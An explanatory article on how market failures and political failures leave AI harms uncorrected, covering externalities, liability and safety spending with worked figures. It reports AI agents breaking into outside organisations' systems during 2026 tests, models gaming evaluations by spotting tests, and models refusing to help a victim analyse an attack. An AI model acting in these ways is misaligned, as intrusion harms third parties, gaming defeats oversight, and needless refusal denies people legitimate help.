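# Market failure and political failure as sources of AI risk

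## What are market failure and political failure, and when does a harm stay uncorrected?

Market failure and political failure are economic terms for two ways a society can end up with more of a harm than it would choose. A market failure occurs when voluntary trade does not reflect a cost or benefit, so firms produce too much or too little of something. A political failure occurs when the political process does not adopt a correction that would leave society better off, or adopts a measure that makes things worse. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use both ideas to ask why a company might release a system that endangers outsiders, and why a government might let it. They mostly have in mind frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

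The theory is much older than these companies and developed from problems with smoke, railways and noise.

### Costs and benefits that the price leaves out

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it and are not charged or paid for it. *A Theory of “Non-Market Failure”* (Wolf, 1978) uses aircraft noise as one example. With invented figures, a night flight might earn an airline £10,000, cost it £9,000 in fuel, wages and fees, and wake 2,000 people who would each have paid £1 to stay asleep. The airline makes £1,000, so it flies. But the lost sleep is worth £2,000, so the flight leaves everyone taken together £1,000 worse off.

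Internalising a cost means making whoever causes it bear it, so that they take it into account in their decisions. A charge of £2,000 per flight would do this, and so would a right for residents to sue for the same sum. The airline would then cancel the flight, move it to midday or buy quieter engines, whichever was cheapest, and the government would not need to know which that was. Internalising a cost reduces a harm only as far as avoiding the harm costs less than suffering it. If the noise did only £500 of harm, the airline would pay the £500 and fly anyway, which is the right result by the economist's standard.

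Wolf states the general condition in a footnote. Output is at the efficient level when

marginal cost = what the buyer would pay + the sum of what everyone else would pay,

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and the last term is negative if other people would pay to be rid of it. A firm left to itself drops the last term. It therefore produces too much where outsiders lose and too little where they gain. AI has externalities of both signs. A researcher who uses a model to find a drug benefits patients who never paid the developer. On the other side, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, count scams, blackmail and fake intimate images among the harms with good documentation, though they find little systematic data on how common these are.

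A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists and from which no one can easily be shut out. For example, a household that refuses to pay for street lighting still benefits from it, so each household has a reason to let the others pay. Wolf treats the public good as the extreme case of an externality, in which the buyer's own term in the formula falls to zero and only the benefit to others remains. Published safety research is close to a public good. If one developer pays for a method of detecting hidden flaws in a model and publishes it, its rivals can use the method for free. A lower risk of human extinction would be a public good for the whole world, and many of the people who would benefit are not yet born. For those two reasons, according to a lecture from the Australian Treasury (2026), both markets and governments can be expected to invest too little in reducing such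 risks. Advanced AI is the lecture's first example.

Information asymmetry means that one party to a trade knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows more about the condition of its gearbox than a buyer does. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not pay extra for a sound one, so sellers of sound cars lose out. A firm that licenses an AI model from a developer is in a similar position to the car buyer, since it usually cannot repeat the developer's safety tests.

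Some of AI's dangers, however, are unknown to developers as well as outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer may also miss a dangerous ability. A duty to publish test results helps when developers know more than outsiders, but it does little when neither knows about the danger.

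### Political failure

Economists had a well-developed theory of market failure long before they agreed on what political failure meant. In *Efficient Policy Choice in a Representative Democracy* (1995, published in 1998 as *Sources of inefficiency in a representative democracy*), Besley and Coate noted that the phrase "political failure" was common but a precise definition was hard to find. They based theirs on the textbook account of market failure, which works out which outcomes people's tastes and the available technology allow, then models what markets produce. A market fails if another feasible outcome would have been better for everyone. Besley and Coate similarly work out what a government could achieve with the taxes and other instruments it really has, then model what elected politicians choose. They define political failure as a case where another feasible policy would have made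 every citizen better off.

In one of their examples, political failure occurs without lobbyists or ignorant voters. The numbers here are chosen to fit their model. A country has ten citizens, five earning 6 a year and five earning 2. Elections are tied, so each side wins half the time. When a low earner wins, he taxes all income and shares it out equally, and everyone gets 4. When a high earner wins, there is no tax. A low earner can therefore expect 3 on average. Suppose a low earner in office can introduce a free training scheme that would raise the earnings of two of his own group to 4.8. Those two would then rather keep their earnings than take an equal share of 4.56. They would vote with the high earners, redistribution would end, and the remaining low earners would get 2. So he refuses the scheme, although everyone could have gained from it if later taxes had stayed as they were. In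 another example, an office-holder turns down a worthwhile project because it hurts his supporters now and he cannot bind his successor to compensate them.

Under this strict definition, a safety rule that costs a developer's shareholders money would not count as a missed improvement unless somebody compensated them. Much of the writing on AI policy uses a looser test, under which a correction leaves society better off if its gains exceed its losses. The wider definition of political failure given at the start is based on this looser test.

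Politicians can fail by not acting, by acting for the industry, or by acting badly, and the remedies for these failures conflict. In the airport example, a council that never debates the noise has not acted. If it charges only airlines that are new to the airport, it has acted for the established ones. If it sets the £2,000 charge for every night flight in the country, it has acted badly, because the charge grounds flights that earn £1,000 and do £500 of harm, and each grounded flight is a net loss of £500.

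Besley and Coate's examples all involve inaction. Governments can also act in an industry's favour, as the literature on regulatory capture describes. Capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces that literature to the economist George Stigler. It defines regulatory failure as intervention that misses its stated aims or does net harm. This definition leaves out inaction, and that omission matters for AI because few binding rules apply to it.

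Wolf examines bad action, asking why public agencies disappoint even when they were created in response to a real market failure. An agency has no sales figures by which to judge its work, so it adopts private goals, usually a larger budget. Wolf calls these goals "internalities", by analogy with externalities. He quotes a 1972 instruction in which the head of the United States Navy urged commanders to meet a spending target that had just risen by over $400 million, because a shortfall might reduce the next year's funding. Wolf's other types of government failure are costs that are unnecessarily high and tend to rise, unfair distribution, and side effects far from the target, which he calls "derived externalities". For example, American aircraft noise standards strained relations with France and Britain, whose supersonic airliner Concorde was too loud.

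Berg (1985), in *Public Deficiencies*, objected that Wolf's comparison is lopsided because a market is one elementary process for making decisions, while a "nonmarket" combines several. The objection has some force for AI, where a legislature may fail to pass a law for reasons unrelated to why an agency enforces one badly.

The "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues illustrates the conflict between remedies. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Slower procedures make a government less likely to act badly but more likely to not act at all.

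### When a harm stays uncorrected

A harm stays uncorrected only when the market does not price it and the political system does not fix that. If customers can recognise a bad product and leave, or sue, the seller already has a reason to improve it, and legislative inaction does no damage. If the market does not price the harm but a competent authority charges for it, the harm falls to a tolerable level. The economic case for worrying about AI therefore needs evidence both that developers ignore a harm and that governments are slow or captured.

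An imperfect market therefore does not by itself justify intervention. Wolf calls market failure a necessary but not sufficient condition for public policy, and he cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who had made the same point by 1901. The best-known statement is by Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*. He complained that economists presented policy as a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", found that reality fell short, and declared it inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach and wanted economists to compare real institutions instead.

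Demsetz listed three fallacies that the nirvana approach leads to. The "grass greener" fallacy is assuming that the alternative works better without examining it. The "free lunch" fallacy is forgetting that the remedy has costs. The "people could be different" fallacy is judging an arrangement by how it would work if people had different motives. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), a blog post that reprints the passage, applies this to government by pointing out that self-interested legislators write the policy and self-interested regulators carry it out.

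An argument for AI regulation is mistaken if it compares a real developer, with investors to satisfy, to an ideal regulator who knows how dangerous each model is and wants only to protect the public. Someone who rejects a rule because a real agency would be clumsy, and then trusts courts, insurers and reputations to handle the harm, makes the same mistake by comparing a real government with an ideal market. Besley and Coate apply the same caution to their own concept of political failure, which they write is no more a reason to give up democracy than market failure is a reason to give up markets. Wolf considers it "indeterminate" in general which failure is larger, and leaves the question to case-by-case study.

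Demsetz's case-by-case method depends on having past cases to study, though. There are decades of them for aircraft noise, but neither markets nor governments have a comparable record of success or failure with AI systems that escape their developers' control. Applying the method to such systems therefore means relying on judgment about incentives.

### Five harms from AI

It is much easier to make the responsible party pay for some AI harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues sort AI harms by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts the catastrophic ones along several dimensions. The useful facts for the economic question are who bears the harm, when it appears, and whether anyone can trace or undo it. The entries below are rough judgments about a typical case.

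| Harm | Who bears it | When it appears | Can anyone trace it? | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice to a customer | The customer, who has a contract with the seller | Days to months later | Usually, from the record of the conversation | Mostly, with money; not an injury to health |
| Cyberattack on a third party | The organisation attacked and its users, who may have no dealings with the developer | Hours to months later | The attack often, the AI system's part in it seldom | In part; repairs restore systems but cannot recall stolen data |
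| Help to a maker of biological weapons | Anyone, in any country | Possibly years after the help | With difficulty | No, once people have died |
| Loss of control of a system | Possibly everyone, including the developer's staff and owners | Unknown; perhaps with little warning | Perhaps, but too late for payment to matter | Possibly not |
| Concentration of power | Citizens, workers and firms that lose income or influence | Gradually, over years | No single act to trace | With difficulty, since those who gained can resist |

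Markets are best equipped to correct faulty advice because the victim is the customer. The main obstacle is information asymmetry. A cyberattack harms a stranger, so the harm is a clear externality. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence on attackers' use of AI, mostly incident reports, rarely allows confident attribution. An attacker can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download, on his own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

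The size of the harm from AI help with biological weapons is disputed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still barriers, and researchers cannot easily or even legally test how much AI advice helps.

It is not obvious that misuse of this kind counts as the developer's externality. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, points out that people are also "dual-use", able to do good or harm, and that this doesn't mean the labour market is broken. She leaves open whether a special market failure exists. One seems to exist wherever a developer could prevent some misuse for less than the harm it causes but has no financial reason to try. Siegmann also gives reasons to think AI is harder to control than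 earlier dual-use technologies: many more actors develop it, mostly for profit; a thief can copy a model without the owner noticing; and the threats are less well understood.

Loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, differs in that the developer would be among the victims. This gives the developer's owners some reason for care, but they weigh their own lives and fortunes, which are a tiny part of the total at stake. Safety spending falls short as a result, though by how much is a separate question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, suggests that an effort comparable to the 4 percent of GDP that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic could be worthwhile.

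Markets can correct a harm even when it is years away. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who admires markets and has written a free-market textbook, describes a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years. He repairs it even if he plans to sell this year, because the repair raises the price of the house. But nobody owns the safety of the general public or can sell it. The essay therefore presents AI as a danger that exploits the particular weaknesses of markets. The lower rows of the table also suggest that the two conditions for an uncorrected harm tend to occur together. Damage that is slow, scattered or hard to trace is difficult both to sue over and to campaign on.

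### Efficient and still unjust

All of this measures harm by efficiency, which is one standard among several. The flight that does £500 of harm and earns £1,000 passes the test even if the residents receive no compensation, and they may reasonably think they have been wronged. Economists disagree about whether such unfairness is a market failure. A policy textbook by David Weimer and Aidan Vining, quoted in the magazine *Regulation*, counts an unfair distribution of goods as one. Wolf says most economists do not. He compromises by calling it a market "inadequacy", and observes that public decisions usually depend at least as much on who gains and who pays as on the totals.

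The distinction matters most for the last row of the table. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, warns that without suitable measures, including competition policy and changes to political institutions, AI could produce inequality that "would dwarf anything experienced to date". Some of that inequality could arise even if every price were correct and every contract honest, simply because machines did most work more cheaply than people. A worker who lost his livelihood that way could still object to the result, but no externality would have caused his loss, so a tax that corrected every externality would not address his objection.

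## Why would a developer spend too little on safety even without rivals?

If only one company in the world trained advanced AI models, it would still tend to spend too little on safety, even though it could take as long as it liked without being overtaken. It would pay the full cost of each precaution, while much of the benefit would go to outsiders whom an accident would otherwise have harmed.

### The firm's optimum and society's optimum

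A worked example shows how large the gap can be. All of its numbers are illustrative. A firm is about to release a system that might cause one serious accident. If the firm spends x million dollars on safety, the probability of the accident is

p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/100).

With no spending on safety, the risk is 10%, and each $69 million spent halves it. The first few million dollars therefore reduce the risk much more than the last few.

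The accident would cost the firm itself $10 billion in lost business, repairs and damages. Its managers want the lowest possible total of safety spending and expected loss, which in millions of dollars is

x + 10,000 × p(x).

They should keep spending until another $1 million on safety saves only $1 million in expected losses. Another $1 million lowers the probability by about p(x)/100, so they should stop when 10,000 × p(x)/100 = 1. At that point the risk is 1%, and they have spent 100 × ln 10, or about $230 million.

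Suppose the accident also does $990 billion of harm to other people, so that the total loss is $1 trillion. Replacing 10,000 with 1,000,000 in the same condition gives a remaining risk of 0.01% and spending of 100 × ln 1,000, or about $691 million.

| | Counting only the firm's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $230 million | $691 million |
| Remaining risk of an accident | 1% | 0.01% |
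| Expected loss to the firm | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss to other people | $9.9 billion | $99 million |

Moving from the first column to the second costs the firm $461 million and reduces the expected harm to other people by $9.8 billion. But the firm's own expected loss falls by only $99 million, so its owners are $362 million worse off. Managers can refuse the extra spending without being reckless or misinformed, since in this example they know the risk exactly and are doing what their shareholders hired them to do.

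The firm spends a third of the right amount and leaves the risk a hundred times as high as it should be, so a safety budget can look respectable and still be far too small. The size of the gap also depends on how well safety spending works. If it worked a tenth as well (1,000 in place of 100 in the exponent), the firm would spend nothing and leave the risk at 10%. The right amount would be $4.6 billion, which would cut the risk to 0.1%.

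### Who paid for the accidents of 2026

Developers' AI models have already harmed outsiders in this way. In 2026, during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) entered the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A lawsuit described in Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) puts the number of OpenAI agents involved at about 700. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and organised its own defence, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face reported no effect on its other customer-facing services, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

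Victims cannot seek compensation for an intrusion they don't know about. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. One lost several hundred rows of data, and a security company lost login credentials. The earliest intrusion was in April, but Anthropic did not contact the victims until July 27, and at least two of them had not known about the intrusions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*.

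OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed, and an investment would not have been compensation. A non-profit legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the time the group's staff had spent explaining the incident to regulators and the public. In its complaint, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, the group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

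California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, seeking to make it give up any profits from risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit raises the question of whether courts can use liability to shift such costs back to developers. Both developers bore some costs without a court order when they investigated their incidents and paused some of their work.

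The intrusions are clear externalities, but they don't prove that the developers spent too little on safety, because a firm that spent the right amount would still have occasional accidents. Anthropic's own account does more to suggest underspending. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test sessions after OpenAI's disclosure, and that it conceded it could have done more to review its logs. Anthropic could have run that check earlier, and outsiders would have benefited most.

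OpenAI's spokesperson replied to California that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. This may be a fair defence against being singled out, but a shared problem could arise equally well because all the developers have the same weak incentive to spend on safety or because nobody yet knows how to solve it.

### Research that others can use for free

Published safety research is close to a public good, and many others besides a developer's rivals can use it for free. Suppose a method for detecting hidden flaws in a model costs $50 million to develop. It would save the developer $30 million in accidents and save universities, hospitals and future AI companies another $200 million. The method is well worth developing, but the developer would lose $20 million by paying for it alone.

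The developer could keep the method secret and charge for it. Some users would then go without, even though letting them use it would cost nothing. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to check the method for mistakes. And some of the people who would gain cannot pay because their companies do not exist yet.

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies may have too little reason to invest in research that reduces harm, because so much of the harm falls on third parties. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that governments should treat the tools and reference data for checking AI output as public goods.

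The shortage of safety spending should be smaller where the research also improves the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard safety technique, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes the model more helpful as well as less harmful, so a developer can recover the cost from customers. The shortage should be largest for work that makes a model easier to check but no more useful.

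### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers would pay for some safety if they could recognise it. A hospital might pay $1 million a year more for a model that gives half as many dangerous answers, and a developer might be able to build one for $400,000 a year. Both would gain from the deal. But if the hospital cannot tell the improved model from the old one, it will not pay more, and the developer has no reason to improve it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that firms that misjudge the safety of their own products also invest less in it than customers want.

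Published test scores do not solve the hospital's problem, because a model can score well and still give unsafe medical advice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. In another study they cite, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

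Buyers have little independent information about how safe a developer's practices are. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, and that no standardised external audit exists. California alleges in its complaint, according to IBTimes UK, that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. The allegations are untested and most of the incidents may have been minor, but a customer comparing developers would still have wanted to know the larger number.

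Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to the companies that use AI agents. They note that people could check the output of the first popular AI products, such as chat and images, in seconds. Agents do longer jobs, which take expert time to check. Suppose an agent's work on one task is worth $100 and checking it costs $60. If the user doesn't check it, there is a 1% chance of a failure that costs the user $1,000 and outsiders $10,000. The user expects to make $90 without the check and $40 with it, so the user skips it. When the harm to outsiders is included, the unchecked task loses $10 on average. A developer that invests in making its agents easy to check will find few buyers among such users.

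Catalini and colleagues offer a theoretical model, so their paper does not show how often companies make this choice. They also see a reason for optimism, because they expect companies to profit from guaranteeing the results of AI work. A developer confident in its AI model could offer a warranty that a careless one could not afford. But a warranty to the customer would not cover the $10,000 cost that falls on everyone else.

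### How much would be enough?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimated how much should be spent to reduce the risk of the most extreme harm, human extinction. He starts with the comparison to Covid-19 mentioned earlier. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. But Jones doesn't rely heavily on it, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that the 4% of GDP the United States gave up was the right amount.

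His second argument uses the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing a death when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, spreading the payment over that time gives 5 to 10% of income a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, so they should pay less if spending removes only part of it.

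Jones's full model handles that with the same kind of curve as p(x) above, plus a floor that no amount of money can lower. In his baseline case:

- the risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%;
- the lives of future generations count for nothing.

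The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is halved, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5%.

These inputs are guesses, and Jones treats them as such. He ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs called for at least 1%. But in 33% of the runs the best amount was zero. Spending is worthwhile in his model only if, roughly,

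effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay > 1.

Willingness to pay here means how much people would give, in years of GDP, to eliminate the part of the risk that can be removed. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If safety spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the right amount to spend would be nothing.

The result therefore depends as much on how effective safety spending is as on how great the danger is, and nobody has good data on effectiveness. Jones draws effectiveness from a range between useless and almost completely effective, with every value equally likely, and a different range would give a different average. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is "straightforward to justify".

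Jones's model has no AI company. The person choosing how much to spend represents the whole population and bears the whole loss, so the model estimates the best level of spending for society rather than the level a firm would choose. Jones calls his calculation selfish because it ignores future generations, but a firm's calculation is far more selfish because it also ignores most people alive today. He says the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities", but he does not estimate how far their safety spending falls short of society's optimum.

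### What customers, scandal and shared danger can do

A defender of markets can point out that the worked example simply assumes the firm has $10 billion at stake. Customers punish unreliable products, bad publicity frightens investors, and a developer's staff would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Each of these raises the firm's stake and so its spending on safety.

Customers are the most dependable of the three. A product that harms its buyers loses sales, and some of the resulting safety also protects other people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose failure could hurt its passengers, pedestrians or other drivers. A buyer who insists on good brakes also makes pedestrians safer. Similarly, a business wants an AI agent that stays within its instructions, and such an agent is less likely to break into a stranger's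 computers.

In other cases, though, customers' interests differ from outsiders'. Someone who uses an AI tool to make a fake intimate image of a classmate gets what they wanted, while the classmate suffers, and Bengio and colleagues treat that suffering as a typical market failure. Customers may also leave because of a safeguard. When Hugging Face was fighting off the July attack, it asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because their safety rules did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Hugging Face switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The refusal made nobody safer, and it shows that a developer can lose business by being too cautious as well as by being careless.

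Fear of scandal gives a developer a reason to prevent some harms to strangers, provided that someone traces them to the developer. Anthropic reviewed its old tests within days of OpenAI's embarrassment. *Both eyes open* (2023), a modelling paper on AI regulation, points out that one disaster could also provoke a government backlash against every AI company. A sole developer would bear all of that backlash, so it has more reason to fear it than one firm among many. But the same fear gives a company a reason to keep quiet about accidents, which often costs less than preventing them.

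A developer has reason to spend more on safety if an accident would also kill its own staff, but it may still spend too little. Suppose the accident in the worked example would kill the firm's 5,000 employees, and the firm values their lives at $10 million each. Its stake rises from $10 billion to $60 billion. It then spends $409 million and leaves a risk of 0.17%, down from 1% but still 17 times the right level. The gap would widen again if the accident killed everyone, because the lives of the 340 million people in the United States, valued at the same rate, are worth 68,000 times as much as those of the staff.

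The staff may also be willing to take larger gambles than the public. Jones's slides describe a thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Someone who values each doubling of consumption equally would accept a 33% chance of death. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, although even they might accept 25% if AI also halved death rates from disease. Jones wonders in passing whether entrepreneurs are not very risk-averse. If so, founders who face the same danger as everyone else could still believe in taking a risk that most of the public would reject.

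The table gives a rough judgment of how far each motive covers the five harms described earlier.

| Harm | Losing customers | Fear of scandal | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice to a customer | Strong, if the customer notices | Moderate | Weak |
| Cyberattack on a third party | Weak; the victim may not be a customer | Moderate, if someone traces it | Weak |
| Help to a maker of biological weapons | Weak | Strong if traced, but perhaps years late | Moderate |
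| Loss of control of a system | Moderate for small failures | Strong for small failures, useless after a fatal one | Moderate; staff are a tiny share of the victims |
| Concentration of power | Weak; customers may gain | Weak | None; owners may gain |

### If the risk is small

Spending little on safety is not a failure if there is little risk to prevent. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, called existential risk from AI "still science fiction" and warned against a mistake known as Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet, which holds $10, and promises to bring you $1 million in return. If you give him a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping his word, the offer has an expected value of $100, but handing over the wallet would still be foolish. Multiplying a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous loss can justify almost any safety budget in the same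 way.

The warning applies less well to Jones, whose baseline risk of 1% is not tiny and who counts only people now alive. But the 1% is an assumption, supported by surveys of researchers and not by any record of past events. Naudé's reassurance is now less convincing, because it relied on AI systems remaining focused tools in very simple situations, and agents that get into a real company's network during a test are no longer in one. Such intrusions are still far less serious than extinction, and the confirmed damage so far is limited. A lawyer quoted by Infobae in October 2026 said that no reported incident of runaway agents had led to a confirmed breach of regulated third-party data.

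In the worked example, an accident would cost $1 trillion, but the firm stands to lose only $10 billion. The right amount of safety spending is zero only if the initial risk is below 0.01%, but the firm spends nothing if the risk is below 1%. Between those two levels, some spending is worthwhile and the firm does none. At an initial risk of 0.1%, for example, the right amount is $230 million. So a sceptic who defends a developer's low spending to prevent a possible trillion-dollar accident needs to show that the risk is well below one in a thousand, not just that it is unlikely.

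Sceptics can also argue that safety work delays benefits to outsiders, such as new medicines. *Both eyes open* concludes that its proposed form of regulation looks unnecessary if the risks are small relative to the benefits of getting new AI capabilities sooner. The worked example leaves out the cost of delay. If each dollar spent on safety also cost outsiders $9 in delayed benefits, the right amount to spend would fall from $691 million to $461 million, still twice what the firm spends. The firm's $230 million would be the right amount only if each dollar spent on safety cost outsiders $99 in delayed benefits.

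## Can liability, insurance or taxes make developers bear the cost?

In principle, a developer and the people its systems might harm could negotiate over the risk themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties to an externality will reach the efficient outcome whichever side the law favours. Suppose a night flight earns an airline £1,000 and costs the people it wakes £2,000. If the residents have a right to quiet, the airline would have to pay them at least £2,000 to fly, so it cancels the flight. If the airline has a right to fly, the residents can offer it £1,500 to cancel, and both sides gain. The airline cancels either way, but in the second case the residents are £1,500 poorer.

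Two thousand residents might manage this through an association, but the possible victims of an AI accident could not, so some rule has to take the place of bargaining. In the example of the firm facing a $1 trillion accident, society's preferred level of safety would leave the firm's owners $362 million worse off and save everyone else $9.8 billion in expected harm. If the 340 million people in the United States shared that benefit equally, each would gain about $29 and could compensate the owners for about $1. But it would cost more than a dollar to find each person and get a signature, and anyone who refused to pay would enjoy the same protection. Giving the public a right to safety would not solve the problem, because the developer would then need everyone's consent and any one person could hold out for a fortune. People who are not yet born could not take part in either bargain.

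### Negligence and strict liability

The oldest such rule is tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that tort law is the only existing legal institution that governs AI development in any general way.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, which economists define as the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. In the worked example, that level is $691 million. A strictly liable firm with unlimited funds would spend that much because it faces the whole loss. A firm under a negligence rule would spend the same amount to avoid liability, and the victims would bear the remaining 0.01% risk.

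Ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Courts reserve strict liability mostly for defective products and "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that strict liability should also cover frontier AI development, as it does the use of dynamite and the keeping of pet tigers. His main reason is that courts in negligence cases examine how a firm carried out an activity, and seldom whether it should have done so at all. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the grocery store endangers more pedestrians than one who takes the short route, but a court will ask only how well he drove. Similarly, if nobody knows how to prevent some dangerous behaviour in a new model, a victim may be unable to name any precaution that the developer omitted.

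Ramakrishnan thinks Weil understates what negligence can do. A court can find that a firm was careless to release a model at all, given the danger that remained, and social custom doesn't excuse such a release the way it excuses a scenic drive. He also objects that strict liability would make developers pay for the harm from their models while most of the benefits still went to others. For example, a strictly liable developer would tend to refuse a request for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could help an attacker, even if the code does more good than harm on average. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately, but a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about that request. Only a subsidy for that particular capability would, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could design one.

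### Firms that cannot pay

Both rules work as described only if the firm can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a judgment for $100,000 exactly like one for $30,000 because either takes everything he has. He also describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets, planning a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant even if society would be better off without it, and then spend too little on running it safely. In his model, a strictly liable firm takes no care at all if its assets are below a certain threshold, and above that threshold its care rises with its wealth.

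Suppose the law makes the firm in the worked example liable for the full $1 trillion, but it has only $100 billion to lose. It stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only a dollar, which happens when 100,000 × p(x)/100 = 1. It therefore spends about $461 million and leaves a risk of 0.1%. That is a tenth of the 1% risk it would have left without liability, when it would have spent $230 million, but still ten times the social optimum. Spending another $230 million would reduce the total expected loss by $900 million, but the firm's own expected loss by only $90 million.

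If a developer owes more in damages than it can pay, its shareholders do not have to cover the rest, however rich they are, because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. A high share price does not ensure that the developer can pay either, because the price might collapse after the accident.

Negligence can do better than strict liability here, because a developer that meets the standard avoids liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. The table assumes that courts set the standard at exactly $691 million and never make mistakes.

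| What the firm can lose | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Spends $230 million; risk 1% | Spends $230 million; risk 1% |
| $100 billion | Spends $461 million; risk 0.1% | Spends $461 million; risk 0.1% |
| $500 billion | Spends $621 million; risk 0.02% | Spends $691 million; risk 0.01% |
| $1 trillion | Spends $691 million; risk 0.01% | Spends $691 million; risk 0.01% |

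With $100 billion to lose, the firm breaks the negligence rule because compliance costs $691 million, while spending $461 million and accepting a 0.1% chance of losing the $100 billion costs $561 million on average. Compliance becomes cheaper only when the firm has about $370 billion to lose.

Ramakrishnan relies on this advantage of negligence, perhaps too heavily. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. With the basic regime, the developer spends $10 million and expects to lose another $50 million (1% of its $5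 billion), for a total of $60 million. It would therefore spend $50 million to escape liability, but not $200 million, although the comprehensive regime is by far the best for society.

The prospect of bankruptcy can also distort what a firm does after an accident. While lawsuits are pending, a developer that expects to lose everything may rush out a risky product in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan compares this to gambling for resurrection.

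### Proving the case

Many victims would not win damages at all, because a victim normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. Suppose a careless developer's model raises hackers' success rate from 50% to 60%. Five out of six successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so each victim who sues is likely to lose, and the developer pays nothing for the sixth of the damage that its model caused.

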